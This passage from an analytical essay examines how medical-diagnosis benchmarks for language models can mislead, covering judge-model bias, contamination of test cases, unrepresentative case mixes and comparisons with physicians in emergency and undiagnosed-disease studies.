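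GPT-OSS-120B graded its own reports in AI Consilium. They ranked second of eight for final conclusions, behind those of GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model. However, GPT-OSS-120B ranked fourth for the reasoning in its first opinions and fifth for the clinical opinions themselves, so it didn't consistently place its own work near the top. Bokov and colleagues acknowledge that it may still have favoured itself. The physicians' ratings can't show whether it did, because the physicians read only reports written by four models from other developers.

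The evidence on whether the judge prefers longer reports is just as weak. AI Consilium compared free-form reports with reports in a fixed structure, which took more text to produce. The structured reports scored higher for seven of the eight models, but by at most 0.064 points on the 0–3 scale. The two versions also had different instructions, so length may not be the reason. GPT-5.6 Sol scored highest on free-form reports although it generated less text per case than six of the other seven models. This suggests that the judge doesn't simply prefer longer reports, but the count covers every stage of the process, not just the report that the judge read.

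Style and length are less likely to influence a judge that only has to compare two disease names. The greater danger is that a model will name several diseases to improve its chances. SDBench's rubric penalizes unrelated additions, but a judge told only to check whether the right disease appears in the answer would not penalize them.

Researchers could measure whether a judge model favours models from its own company. Physicians would grade a sample of answers from every model without knowing which model wrote them, and the researchers would use those grades to calculate the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each model. A second judge from another company could grade the same answers. If each judge ranked its own company's models higher than the other judge did, the researchers could use the physicians' grades to determine which ranking was more accurate.

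### What a grading report should disclose

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study outside medicine, provides a useful model. It uses GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of reviewer comments on scientific papers make similar points. It reports the judge's results on 164 human-labelled pairs as counts, with GPT-5.4 correctly identifying 61 of the 70 similar pairs and 91 of the 94 different ones. It corrects the main results for these errors, includes the uncertainty in the final intervals, and states the assumption that the error rates hold for all 65,704 pairs.

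A test that uses medical cases should report how many right answers its judge accepted and rejected, and how many wrong answers it accepted and rejected. Accuracy, F1 and kappa are no substitute, because a reader can't reliably calculate both error rates from them. The test should report these counts separately for each model, and for doctors if the same judge grades their answers. At two minutes an answer, one physician could grade 200 answers in under seven hours, so a second physician could grade the same answers to show how often two experts agree.

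Readers also need to know the exact version of the judge, its instructions, and whether it was given the whole case or only the two diagnoses. Researchers should illustrate their rule for a correct answer with borderline examples, such as a missing subtype or the wrong bacterium, and report the scores under a stricter and a looser rule. Because companies withdraw and update their models, researchers should also publish the answers and the judge's decisions so that others can regrade the answers with a different judge.

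## Whether models have already seen the cases

Even perfect grading can't show whether a model worked out a diagnosis or recalled it from its training data. Journals make case reports public, and companies that build language models collect huge amounts of published text, so the training data may include the test cases. A model trained on a case report may name the correct disease but fail to diagnose a similar patient whose case it wasn't trained on.

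### How an answer can reach a model

The published case report may have been in the model's training data, a problem called contamination. The vignette may state or imply the diagnosis. If the model has a search tool, it may find the report during the test.

Search is the easiest of these problems to deal with because researchers can usually switch it off. But CaBot needs search, and its collection includes abstracts for some of the NEJM cases. Buckley and colleagues therefore blocked each case's own abstract, using the article's permanent identifier. That wouldn't stop CaBot from finding a later paper that mentions the same patient.

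Answers left in the vignette take more work to remove, especially when a case includes images. *MedReaMM* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines case histories with scans and other medical images. GPT-5 first removed diagnostic interpretations from the captions. Three medical students then compared each case with the original article, looking for a named diagnosis, a caption that interpreted the image, or an image taken after the diagnosis, such as one showing the patient's recovery. The team discarded any case that at least two students flagged.

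The students' average kappa was 0.68, so they disagreed fairly often, and a leak that only one of them noticed could stay in. Two senior physicians later reviewed the cases for accuracy and completeness, but not for leaks. Wei and colleagues kept 625 of the 2,867 cases they had collected, but some were dropped for reasons other than leaks, so the share removed isn't a leakage rate. Some of the unpublished referral letters given to CaBot also named the diagnosis.

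A published case is a poor test of a model that was trained on the article, because the model may have memorized the diagnosis. Open-access reports are especially likely to be in training data because anyone can download them in bulk, and copies are often on the publisher's site, in PubMed Central and in research datasets. MedCaseReasoning provides thousands of its converted cases, with answers, as training material.

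A paywall does little to keep NEJM cases out of training data. Subscribers discuss the cases in public, other articles summarise them, and a company can pay for access. Nori and colleagues barred their physicians from using search engines, but accept that some models may have trained on the cases in some form.

A model can legitimately learn medicine from case reports, as a doctor would, such as the fact that Erdheim-Chester disease hardens the leg bones. Its score is misleading when it recalls the diagnosis from the test patient's own report. Scores can also exaggerate progress, because newer models have had more opportunity to learn the older cases. The 70 CPCs on which o1-preview beat GPT-4 were already in print when researchers tested GPT-4 in 2023, and o1-preview was released the following year.

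### What models remember of medical text

*Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (2025) examines models that researchers had trained further on medical literature, on standard medical tests, or on more than 13,000 inpatient records from Yale New Haven Health. Memorisation was common, and significantly more common than in studies of general text. The models memorised boilerplate, sensitive information about patients, and useful content such as clinical guidelines. These findings concern further training on medical text, so they don't show that o3 or Gemini memorised particular case reports during their original training.

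*EarlyDx* (2026) includes a test that works on commercial models, whose training data outsiders can't inspect. The researchers cut radiology reports from a widely circulated hospital database in half and asked each model to continue them. They compared each continuation with the real second half. They also compared it with a randomly chosen report, because radiologists use so many stock phrases that some overlap is inevitable.

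Two commercial models reproduced a few runs of ten tokens (words or parts of words) from the real reports and none from the random ones. The longest match was twelve tokens, which could be a stock phrase. The researchers concluded that they could neither establish memorisation nor rule it out. A model can also learn the link between a patient and a diagnosis without being able to reproduce the text, so finding no matches wouldn't prove that the model had never seen the case.

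The study's better argument that memory didn't explain the scores was that the models mostly missed diagnoses the record didn't state. A model that remembered the patients should have been able to supply those diagnoses.

Gemini 2.5 Pro's score for recalling the sources of medical claims in CPC-Bench is indirect evidence that models can remember a good deal of medical literature. Accuracy on this task was lower for papers published before 1990 or after 2020. But a paper cited in NEJM is probably mentioned in many other texts. A model is less likely to remember an ordinary case report, which may hardly be mentioned again.

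### Comparing older and newer cases

Direct evidence that a model has already seen a case is hard to get, so researchers usually compare its accuracy on cases published before and after its training cutoff, the date at which its training data ends. If the model has memorized answers, its accuracy should be lower on the later cases.

SDBench's 56 held-out cases come from 2024 and 2025, and most were published after the training cutoffs of the models tested in the preprint. The AI systems did about as well on them as on the other 248, and often slightly better. Nori and colleagues conclude that memorisation doesn't explain their results. In one chart caption they call the newer cases "provably outside the training corpora", but in the main text they claim this only for most of them. Buckley and colleagues made the same kind of comparison on CPC-Bench and found "similar performance".

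These results are good evidence against a very large effect. If o3 had been reciting most of the older answers, its accuracy on new cases should have collapsed. A moderate effect is another matter, because there are so few new cases. For a model that gets 80% of 56 cases right, the 95% margin of error is:

1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 56) = 0.105, or about 10 points either way

The score on the older cases also has a margin of error, so the two scores would have to differ by about 12 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. If remembering the older cases raised a model's score on them by 10 points, this check would miss the effect more than half the time.

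The comparison on CPC-Bench is probably no more precise. Buckley and colleagues give o3's training cutoff as 31 May 2024, and their 377 cases run from January 2015 to February 2025. If the cases are spread evenly, only about 28 came after the cutoff, and o3's score of 84% would have a margin of error of about 14 points on those cases.

NEJM can't supply new cases fast enough to solve this. The table assumes that all of its roughly forty conferences a year are suitable.

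| New cases | Margin of error at 80% accuracy | Years of NEJM conferences |
|---|---|---|
| 56 | ±10 points | 1.4 |
| 100 | ±8 points | 2.5 |
| 246 | ±5 points | 6 |
| 1,537 | ±2 points | 38 |

Two studies with more cases did find a drop. In *LiveClin*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) made 200 question sets from open-access case reports published in each of five consecutive half-years. GPT-5 solved up to 45.0% of the cases published before its cutoff, and nearly 10 percentage points fewer of those published after. The other models they tested showed the same pattern.

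With 200 cases in each set, though, a gap of that size is about the smallest that chance wouldn't easily explain. The comparison also exaggerates the fall because it uses GPT-5's best result on the earlier material, 45.0%. The models all faced the same new cases, so they may all have done worse because those cases were harder. The team left out the physician review for this pilot to save money.

Yan, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LiveMedBench*, tested 38 models on questions that patients and doctors had posted in online medical communities, not on case reports. They found that 84% of the models did worse on cases from after their cutoffs. They present this as confirmation of the risk of contamination, but in their error analysis, the models regained much of the lost performance when given relevant medical references. Outdated medical knowledge would explain that recovery at least as well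 as the loss of remembered answers would. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop they found to both causes, without separating them.

An older model can help separate contamination from difficulty. Suppose a model scores 80% on cases from 2022 and 72% on cases from 2025, while a model trained before 2022 scores 60% and 55%. The older model can't have read either set, so its five-point drop suggests that the newer cases are harder. Contamination or outdated knowledge could then account for only about three points of the newer model's eight-point drop. This estimate combines four scores, which makes its margin of error even wider.

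The cutoff is also an imperfect guide to which cases a model has seen. A developer may announce one date but use newer text in later stages of training, and a case can circulate before it is officially published. A CPC, for instance, is presented at a hospital before it is published as an article.

Any test set's cases can end up in the training data of later models. The *Science* study of SDBench used newer models than the preprint did and appeared well over a year after the benchmark's newest cases. The preprint's check on o3 doesn't rule out that a model trained after those cases were published had seen them.

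### Keeping the cases new

The simplest way to avoid testing a model on cases it has already seen is to use only recent reports. Qiu, Wu and colleagues did this in *Evolving Interactive Diagnostic Agents in a Virtual Clinical Environment* (2025) for part of DiagBench, a test in which the model orders examinations before it gives a diagnosis. They sampled 3,000 open-access reports published after January 2025 and kept 631. They excluded the rest because a language model couldn't extract a usable case or because physicians rejected the result.

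Those 631 case reports make up only 28% of DiagBench. The rest of the cases come from hospital records, a collection of medical transcripts and a synthetic dataset, none of which has a date limit, so a model's overall score may include cases it saw in training. The date limit on the case reports helps only with models whose training ended before the reports were published.

Wang and colleagues plan to replace their whole test every January and July. They reason that developers stop collecting data six to eight months before they release a model, so cases from the last six months should be new to it. The first full set has 1,407 reports from the first half of 2025, with an average of 4.7 multiple-choice questions per report on diagnosis, treatment and follow-up. A model gets credit for a case only if it answers every question about it correctly.

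The best of 26 models solved 35.7% of the cases, where solving a case meant answering all its questions correctly. With an average of 4.7 questions per case, a model that got each question right 80% of the time, independently of the others, would score about the same (0.80^4.7 ≈ 0.35). The figure therefore can't be compared with the roughly 80% that models score on SDBench, and the difference between the two doesn't measure contamination.

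Each renewal costs an estimated $53,500 and takes 11 days. Most of the money pays physicians for checking, which took 1,772 hours for the first set at $24 an hour. At $100 an hour, the checking alone would cost about $177,000. Having 1,407 cases does improve precision, with a margin of two or three points, but each renewal needs new funding.

Yan and colleagues collect new material every week and rely much more on language models to check it. Their test had 2,756 cases in February 2026, and GPT-5.2 had the top score, 39.2%. The test measures how many points from a physician's advice the model covers, so it can only partly replace a test of diagnosis.

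Another approach is to keep the questions private. CPC-Bench has a private leaderboard to which developers can submit models, and its makers plan to release 100 cases for public use. Keeping questions private stops developers from training on the exact questions, but models may already have been trained on the underlying cases, which NEJM has published. Outsiders also can't check the private questions for mistakes.

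Each month, Wang and colleagues test models on a private set of fresh cases to find out whether developers have been tuning their models to the public set. In July 2025 all nine models they list scored 1.3 or 1.4 points higher on the private set than on the public one, and in August all nine scored 1.2 to 1.4 points lower. The team takes these small differences as a sign that the public scores are sound. But the models' scores ranged from 9% to 36%, and fresh cases would normally change such different scores by less uniform amounts. I would want to see the case-level results before relying on this check.

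### Measuring the effect of exposure

Researchers could measure how much exposure helps by controlling which cases a model has seen. They would take a model with freely available weights and 1,000 case reports published after its cutoff, train the model further on a random 500 of them, and test it on all 1,000. Random selection should make the two halves equally difficult and equally up to date, which no comparison by date can guarantee. At around 80% accuracy, the difference between the halves would have a margin of error of about five percentage points. Repeating the training with several copies of each report would show whether widely copied cases are a greater risk.

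That experiment can't show what a commercial model was trained on. Its developer could search the training data for the test cases and publish a list of the matches. Without the developer's help, researchers could give the model only the title of each case, which is too little information for a diagnosis. "A 36-Year-Old Man with Abdominal Pain, Fever, and Hypoxemia", a CPC from 2025, fits a great many diseases. A model that often named the right rare disease from old titles, but almost never from new ones, would be relying on memorized cases. Reasoning alone would so rarely give the right answer that even a few dozen new titles could be enough to show a strong effect.

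The best way to get a score free of contamination is to test a model before the case is published. Journals hold accepted reports for weeks or months, and an independent group could use that time to run models with their search tools switched off. NEJM has already printed a diagnosis by CaBot in one of its 2025 conferences. Open-access journals publish enough reports to test models this way on hundreds of cases at a time, and the score wouldn't depend on an estimate of the training cutoff.

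## Whether published cases resemble ordinary patients

Testing models on unpublished case reports would stop them from recalling the answers, but the patients would still be the ones doctors thought worth writing about. Journals and clinics have very different case mixes, meaning the proportions of common, rare, serious and benign conditions. This affects which answers are right and which mistakes a test can detect.

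### How publication selects patients

A patient's case has to pass several filters to end up in a language model test. The doctors must find it unusual or instructive enough to write up, they normally need a diagnosis, and an editor has to accept the article. Test builders then select from the published cases. MedCaseReasoning, for example, dropped reports with fewer than two plausible alternative diagnoses, which removes patients whose illness was obvious.

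Few diagnoses appear more than once in the resulting collections. Perets and colleagues count 3,271 differently worded diagnoses among the 3,562 cases in CUPCase. Cancer accounts for 18.4% of the cases and heart disease for only 4.3%.

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Before the Answer*, built a test called EDBench-CP from the records of 9,302 emergency patients with chest pain, whatever their diagnosis. The 15 most common diagnoses cover a third of these patients. The most common, at 7.4%, is "chest pain", which repeats the complaint without explaining it. A case report would hardly ever end with such a diagnosis. CUPCase's diagnoses would vary more anyway because it covers all of medicine, but that doesn't explain why so few of them are unexplained symptoms.

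Researchers can't restore an ordinary case mix just by removing rare diseases, because rarity isn't the only thing that gets a case published. According to *A Survey of Patient Demographics in Inflammatory Skin Disease Case Reports*, doctors have published over 11 times as many reports on psoriasis as on alopecia areata, a disease that causes patchy hair loss, although the two are much closer in prevalence. Reports on eczema focus more on male patients, although more women than men have it. The survey offers no clear reason for either imbalance. *Gender bias in clinical case reports* covers 2,582 reports from five leading journals, nearly half of them from NEJM, and finds a smaller imbalance between the sexes, with men making up 54.8% of the patients.

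Journals rarely publish case reports about patients like a man whose cough clears up in ten days, a healthy woman worried about a harmless lump, or someone whose dizziness nobody ever explains.

### Why the case mix changes the right answer

A doctor who judges how likely a disease is needs to know how common it is among similar patients as well as how well it fits the findings. Bayes' rule combines the two. When only two diseases are possible:

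odds after the findings = odds before the findings × how strongly the findings favour one disease over the other

Suppose a patient has either a rare disease, R, or a common one, C, and the findings are 20 times as likely in a patient with R. If C is 100 times as frequent as R:

odds of R against C = (1 ÷ 100) × 20 = 0.2

probability of R = 0.2 ÷ (1 + 0.2) = 17%

If a test set contains equal numbers of patients with R and C:

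odds of R against C = 1 × 20 = 20

probability of R = 20 ÷ (1 + 20) = 95%

Counting patients gives the same result. In the table, 80% of patients with R are assumed to have these findings, compared with 4% of patients with C.

| | Clinic | Test set |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with R | 100 | 100 |
| Patients with C | 10,000 | 100 |
| Patients with R who have the findings | 80 | 80 |
| Patients with C who have the findings | 400 | 4 |
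| Share of patients with the findings who have R | 80 ÷ 480 = 17% | 80 ÷ 84 = 95% |

The best answer to the same vignette is therefore C in the clinic and R in the test. A model that always answered C would be right about 400 of the 480 clinic patients but score only 5% on the test, while one that always answered R would score 95%. Real collections may have an even smaller share of C cases, because doctors have little reason to publish an ordinary one.

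Fukushima, Kurokawa and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of prior probability information on large language model performance*, showed that a model's answers can depend on what it is told about where the patient comes from. They gave 322 quiz cases from the journal *Radiology* to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and asked for a main diagnosis and two alternatives. With no context, the model included the correct diagnosis in 64.9% of cases. This rose to 70.2% when they told the model that these were quiz cases, in which rare diseases were more likely, and fell to 59.9% when they described a patient in a primary care clinic.

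One woman had pelvic actinomycosis, a rare bacterial infection, linked to a contraceptive coil. The model ranked actinomycosis first when it was told the case was from a quiz. In the other two test conditions, it ranked pelvic inflammatory disease first and left actinomycosis off the list. Pelvic inflammatory disease might well have been the better first guess in a real clinic, so the lower score in those conditions doesn't show worse judgement.

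The experiment used one model, now superseded, and ran each prompt once. Mentioning the quiz also raised accuracy on the main diagnosis alone only from 57.8% to 60.2%, a gain that could be due to chance. But the results suggest that part of the problem is easy to fix, because a hospital can tell a model what kind of patients it treats.

### Why these tests can't measure false alarms

A false alarm is a diagnosis of a notable disease in someone who doesn't have one:

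false-alarm rate = false alarms ÷ all patients without a notable disease

If everyone in a test set has a notable disease, the test can show how often a model names the wrong disease but not how often it finds disease in healthy people. Calculating that false-positive rate requires dividing by the number of healthy people in the set, which is zero.

SDBench's cases don't resemble the ordinary mix of patients because they include no healthy people or benign syndromes. Nori and colleagues say they "could not measure false positive rates" and don't know whether the orchestrator's gains carry over to everyday conditions.

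False alarms lead to more tests, which can do harm. *Diagnostic precision of a deep learning algorithm* cites an estimate that 20% to 50% of CT scans in the United States are unnecessary. Each scan exposes the patient to radiation, costs money and may prompt further scans. It can also lead to over-diagnosis, which *Understanding healthcare efficiency* defines as diagnosing an abnormality that would never cause considerable distress or early death. The patient may then have an operation or years of check-ups for something that needed no treatment. In the clinic example, doing a biopsy on all 480 patients because a model suggested it would find 80 cases of R but put 400 people through the procedure needlessly.

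### How models do on common illnesses

The models that Dinc and colleagues tested did much better on common cases than on complex ones. Given the history, examination, and basic blood tests and scans, Claude 3.7 Sonnet diagnosed all 60 common cases correctly. It never diagnosed all the complex cases correctly, even with specialised tests. Two small models, GPT-4o Mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, got between 77% and 83% of the common cases right from the history and examination alone.

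These results are evidence against the idea that models diagnose rare diseases well but common ones poorly. They also support using hard cases to compare models, because the strongest models' scores on the common cases were so close that the differences could be due to chance. However, each of the invented common cases had a "true" diagnosis, so they didn't test whether a model can recognize that a patient has nothing wrong.

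Scores are lower on records of real visits to general practitioners (GPs). In *GPAgentBench-2K* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 16 models questioned a simulated patient, ordered tests, and then either treated the patient or referred them to a specialist. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest diagnostic accuracy, at 70.0%. The models had to gather the evidence themselves and a different judge graded them, so the gap between 70% and 100% doesn't measure how much harder real patients are to diagnose.

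### Whether models over-call disease

The available evidence mostly suggests that language models are biased towards common conditions. If they had absorbed the case mix of medical journals, they would instead diagnose rare diseases too often. *MoBayes* (2026) sorts 49 diseases into three groups by how common they are in the population, and an ordinary language model's accuracy falls sharply in the rarest group. The paper attributes this to training text, which mentions common diseases more often. *Stepwise Diagnostic Evaluation of Chinese Large Language Models* reports a similar gap for four models, which did well on chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a common lung condition, and much worse on a rare disease. In *SUP-MIMIC* (2026), which includes healthy patients, nearly all the models recognised health more reliably than disease.

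In EDBench-CP, Wu, Yang and colleagues looked at patients whom a model misdiagnosed even after seeing the whole record. About 40% of these errors were over-diagnosis or a fixation on heart failure, an abnormal blood result or the wrong organ. The next most common error was under-diagnosis, calling the pain unexplained when the record showed a clear cause.

None of this shows how often a model would tell an ordinary patient that they have a rare disease. A model could miss rare diseases in patients who have them and still suggest them too often to patients who don't. A developer who used MedCaseReasoning's training cases to raise a model's score could also make it more likely to suggest the diseases that journals publish.

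Chen and colleagues measured a related kind of false alarm, the needless referral. Claude Sonnet 4.6 referred 13.4% of the patients whom a GP could have treated, but failed to refer 77.1% of those who needed a specialist. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, needlessly referred 71.8% and missed 40.3%. Which of the two is better depends on the patients. If each model kept the same error rates, its share of correct decisions would change with the case mix as follows:

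| Patients who need a specialist | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 31% |
| 41% (the actual test) | 60% | 41% |
| 90% | 29% | 57% |

Kimi ranks above Claude once more than about 61% of patients need a specialist. This weakens the argument that published cases at least rank models correctly. In Zhu and colleagues' study, hindsight in how the cases were written barely changed the ranking, but a different mix of cases could reverse it. Because the table covers referral decisions rather than diagnoses, it shows that a reversal is possible, not that rankings on CPCs are wrong.

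### Whether models over-test

On SDBench, o3 spent more than twice as much per case as the physicians, but difficult cases can justify many tests. *Evaluating acute image ordering for real-world patient cases via language model alignment* uses the notes of 100 patients admitted to a Boston hospital. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ordered an average of 1.83 scans per patient, compared with 1.41 for clinicians, though the study doesn't report the difference as statistically significant. Claude's choices were also more accurate, so the extra scans weren't necessarily wasteful. In *Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations*, a small OpenAI model suggested further scans for several cancer patients and never recommended palliative care.

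In EDBench-CP, by contrast, four emergency physicians in China ordered tests worth $613 per patient, while the models ordered between $105 and $479. Wu, Yang and colleagues attribute the physicians' spending to defensive medicine, meaning tests that doctors order partly to protect themselves from blame.

All of these patients were ill enough for hospital care, so the figures are weak evidence about people with benign conditions. The closest evidence comes from *Quality and Accountability of ChatGPT in Health Care*, in which healthy people acted out nine common diseases for GPT-3.5 in 2023. The model suggested unnecessary or harmful drugs in 23 of 27 consultations. GPT-3.5 is long obsolete, however, and the study concerned drugs rather than tests.

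### Where doctors want a second opinion

Defenders of published cases can reply that doctors want help with the patients they can't diagnose, not with common illnesses like colds, and that many of those patients have a rare disease. Rare diseases together affect about 5.9% of people, according to *Rare Disease Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models at Scale* (2025). *A Specialized Large Language Model for Clinical Reasoning and Diagnosis* (2025) puts the average wait for an accurate diagnosis at four to eight years. Experience doesn't help much either. Most clinicians see only a few cases of rare blood disease in their careers, according to *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*.

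Bayes' rule supports this reply. In the earlier example, the clinic had 100 patients with R and 10,000 with C. Suppose the doctors settle 99% of the C cases themselves, perhaps because those patients recover on the usual treatment, and none of the R cases. That leaves 100 patients with each disease, the same mix as in the test set, so R is again 95% likely in a patient with the findings. If the doctors settle only 90% of the C cases, 1,000 remain, and the probability of R is 67%.

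The reply therefore holds for a specialist who consults a model after the usual explanations have failed, but not for a patient who types in their first symptoms, because no doctor has yet ruled out the common diseases. Even specialists see patients who turn out to have nothing serious or whom nobody can diagnose, and published cases include almost none of them.

### A test set that would settle the matter

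To build a test set that resembles ordinary patients, researchers would need to include every patient who came to a group of general practices and emergency departments over a fixed period, whatever the outcome. EDBench-CP comes close because it doesn't filter by diagnosis, but it includes only patients whom the hospital admitted. It leaves out the people whom doctors examined and sent home, who were the most likely to have a benign condition.

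The researchers would follow each patient for perhaps six months, so that a finding of "nothing serious" rested on the patient's later health and not just on the first doctor's opinion. The answer key would have to accept "no disease found" and "wait and see" where they were right. The researchers would report each model's false-alarm rate, the share of serious diseases it missed, and the number of tests it ordered for patients who turned out to be well.

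Such a test has to be large, because serious disease is uncommon. If 2% of 5,000 patients had a serious disease, the miss rate would be based on only 100 people, and a rate of 20% would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points. The false-alarm rate would be based on the other 4,900, so a rate of 10% would have a margin of less than one point.

The same models would also diagnose a set of published cases. If the models that did best on those cases also missed the fewest serious diseases among the ordinary patients, without more false alarms or needless tests, published cases would be good enough for choosing a model for general use. If the models ranked differently on the two groups, a high score on published cases would be a reason to consult a model about a baffling patient, but not to let it assess every patient.

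## Whether scores predict performance in real care

Even a written test with an ordinary mix of patients would differ from hospital care, where the record is incomplete and disorganised, nobody knows how the illness will turn out, and someone has to decide whether to act on what the model suggests. Researchers have moved towards these conditions in stages, first testing models on real hospital records, including those of patients whom doctors couldn't diagnose, and then testing doctors who had a model to help them.

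### Emergency patients

Brodeur and colleagues tested OpenAI's o1 on patients from the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. From a two-week period, they randomly picked 80 patients who had been admitted to a general medical ward or intensive care, and retrieved records for 79. The team gave o1 and two specialists in internal medicine the text available at three points: at triage, when a nurse first judged how urgent the case was; after the emergency doctor's evaluation; and on admission. They cut each list of diagnoses to five.

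Two other physicians read each patient's entire record, including later visits, and agreed on a final diagnosis. They then scored the lists on the Bond scale without being told who or what had written them. A list counted as correct if it contained the exact diagnosis or a very close one. The 2024 preprint gives these results:

| Moment | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 65.8% | 54.4% | 48.1% |
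| Emergency doctor's evaluation | 69.6% | 60.8% | 50.6% |
| Admission | 79.7% | 75.9% | 68.4% |

The version in *Science* covers 76 patients. At triage, o1 was correct for 67.1% of them and the two physicians for 55.3% and 50.0%, according to epocrates. o1 was correct for nine more patients than the better physician, a difference that could be due to chance. In the preprint, that difference shrank to three patients by admission, though o1 led both physicians at all three moments.

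The triage record that o1 read included a presumptive diagnosis, and the admission notes included the doctors' assessment and plan. The 79.7% therefore doesn't measure how often o1 would correctly diagnose these patients without a doctor's help. The comparison with the physicians is still fair in this respect, because they read the same text.

The blinding also seems to have been imperfect. One grader answered "can't tell" for 83.5% of the lists and identified the source correctly for 14.8%. If both figures are shares of all the lists, about nine in ten of that grader's guesses were right. The other grader guessed about as often but was usually wrong. Imperfect blinding could have biased the grading of a minority of the lists.

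These results are unusually comparable with those from published cases because the same two physicians graded both kinds of list on the same scale. On 70 CPCs, o1-preview gave the exact or a very close diagnosis in 88.6% of cases. On the emergency records, its successor did so in 66% to 80% of cases. The emergency lists were limited to five diagnoses, which may explain part of the drop. Even so, a hospital that used the CPC score to predict performance on the emergency records would have overestimated it, especially at triage.

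Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) describes one of the patients, who had a blood clot in the lungs and got worse after first improving. The doctors suspected that the medication wasn't working. The model flagged a history of lupus, an immune disease that can inflame the heart, and correctly suggested it as the cause of the decline. Adam Rodman, one of the study's leaders, concluded that the model can handle the "messy real-world data" of an emergency department, but he thought it probably wouldn't have done as well with the records of someone who had spent a month in hospital.

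Brodeur and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept because emergency doctors mainly decide who needs care first, what to do immediately and whether to admit the patient. A doctor can make all of these decisions well without knowing the final diagnosis.

### Emergency patients in a simulation

In the Boston study, the model read whatever the staff had written. The *Science* study of SDBench added a set of more typical emergency cases, in which the participant had to ask for the evidence. EconoTimes reports that Microsoft's orchestrator diagnosed 80% of these cases correctly, compared with 47% for physicians.

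On the emergency cases, the orchestrator scored about the same as the 83% it got on the published cases, but the physicians did much better than they had on the published cases. They were 33 points behind the orchestrator, compared with 61 points on the published cases without references and 47 points with them. Hard published cases therefore exaggerated the orchestrator's advantage over generalists, as one would expect if those cases fall outside most generalists' experience. The gap is still large, but the encounters were simulated, and the study didn't measure the quality of treatment or what happened to patients afterwards.

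*Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), a comment in *Nature Medicine*, summarises a similar simulation by Ferber and colleagues. They used the hospital records of 574 emergency patients with one of eight diagnoses and had models work through an electronic record system on their own. On 311 of those patients, the models were 87.8% accurate and ten physicians were 78.1% accurate. The models also requested more of the relevant procedures, 53.5% against 38.3%.

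The simulated patients in that study gave answers based on text from discharge summaries, which Zhu and colleagues found much easier to diagnose from than the record on arrival. The set also had only eight diagnoses, so it included none of the many rare conditions and unexplained symptoms that emergency doctors see.

The models outperformed physicians in all three comparisons, by about 12 points at triage in Boston, 33 in SDBench and 10 in Ferber and colleagues' simulation. But the size of the lead depends heavily on how the researchers built the test. Physicians' accuracy ranged from 47% to 78% across the tests, and their ability is unlikely to have varied that much.

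### A thousand hospital admissions

Most hospital patients have several illnesses at once, whereas a published case normally has one reference diagnosis. Sarvari and Al-fagih (2025), in *Rapidly Benchmarking Large Language Models for Diagnosing Comorbid Patients*, compared 18 models on 1,000 randomly chosen admissions from MIMIC-IV, a public database of hospital records. The answer key was the full set of diagnosis codes on each patient's record. A language model acted as judge and first decided whether each coded diagnosis could be inferred from the data. If it could, the judge marked it as a hit or a miss:

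hit rate = hits ÷ (hits + misses)

Google's Gemini 2.5 scored 97.4%, but the formula leaves out every diagnosis that the judge considered impossible to infer, so the score can't be compared directly with o1's much lower results in Boston. Suppose a patient has ten coded diagnoses, the judge excludes four, and the model names five of the other six. The hit rate is 5 ÷ 6, or 83%, although the model named only half of the patient's diagnoses. The formula also doesn't penalize false diagnoses, so listing more of them can't lower the score.

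Excluding some diagnoses is reasonable in principle, because no reader can infer an illness that left no trace in the data. But the exclusions depend on the judge model, and the choice of judge affected the results. Gemini 2.5 came first when GPT-4.1 graded the answers, and GPT-4.1 came first in separate experiments graded by the more lenient GPT-4 Turbo. The wording of the prompt also changed the hit rate significantly. Sarvari and Al-fagih, who work for Rhazes AI, call for hospital pilots and more varied data.

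This study is useful evidence that models can recognise documented illnesses in large numbers of real records, but it gives little reason to think they would diagnose 97% of patients. It also doesn't clearly show which model is best.

### Patients whom doctors could not diagnose

The Undiagnosed Diseases Network is an American research programme for patients who remain undiagnosed after extensive tests. Its patients are the closest counterpart in real care to those in a CPC, because they are hard cases on which a doctor would want a second opinion. Unlike CPC case descriptions, their referral letters are written by doctors who are still looking for the answer.

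CaBot's results on the 72 referral letters that Buckley and colleagues gave it varied widely between groups of patients. The groups in this table overlap:

| Letters | Right broad category | Specific disease or gene named |
|---|---|---|
| All 72 | 69.4% | 63.9% |
| 26 patients whom the network later diagnosed | 61.5% | 50.0% |
| 46 patients with only a suggested diagnosis | 73.9% | 71.7% |
| 26 letters that didn't mention the diagnosis | 38.5% | 30.8% |

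The headline figure of 69% has two weaknesses. First, for 46 of the 72 patients, the answer key was an unconfirmed leading hypothesis from network staff who had reviewed all the available records. CaBot's agreement with them is still encouraging, since it had only the letter. Second, CaBot did better on these 46 patients than on those with a diagnosis from the network's evaluation.

The more serious weakness is that in many letters, the referring doctor had already raised the diagnosis as a possibility. If that was true of all 46 letters outside the last row, CaBot named the right category for 40 of them (87%), compared with 10 of the 26 letters without such a hint. Picking the best of several ideas in a letter helps a doctor, but it isn't the same as thinking of a disease that nobody had considered. The 30.8% is a better estimate of that ability, though with 26 letters it has a margin of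 error of about 18 points.

The 90 patients in Shyr and colleagues' study came from the same network, at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, and all eventually received a diagnosis. Half had fallen ill before they were eight months old. The researchers told the models to list specific genetic diseases first and other causes second, and not to give broad categories such as "mitochondrial disorders". GPT-4o listed the exact diagnosis for 12 patients (13.3%) and a small Llama model for nine (10.0%). The network's physicians had reached the diagnosis through clinical review, without further investigation, for five (5.6%).

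Shyr and colleagues report that GPT-4o's lead over the physicians was statistically significant, but their test treated the physicians' 5.6% as exact. That figure represents only five patients, so two or three more or fewer would have changed it substantially. A standard comparison that allows for chance on both sides gives a probability of about 7% that a gap this large would arise by chance, which is above the usual 5% threshold for significance. A test that paired the two results for each patient might give a different answer.

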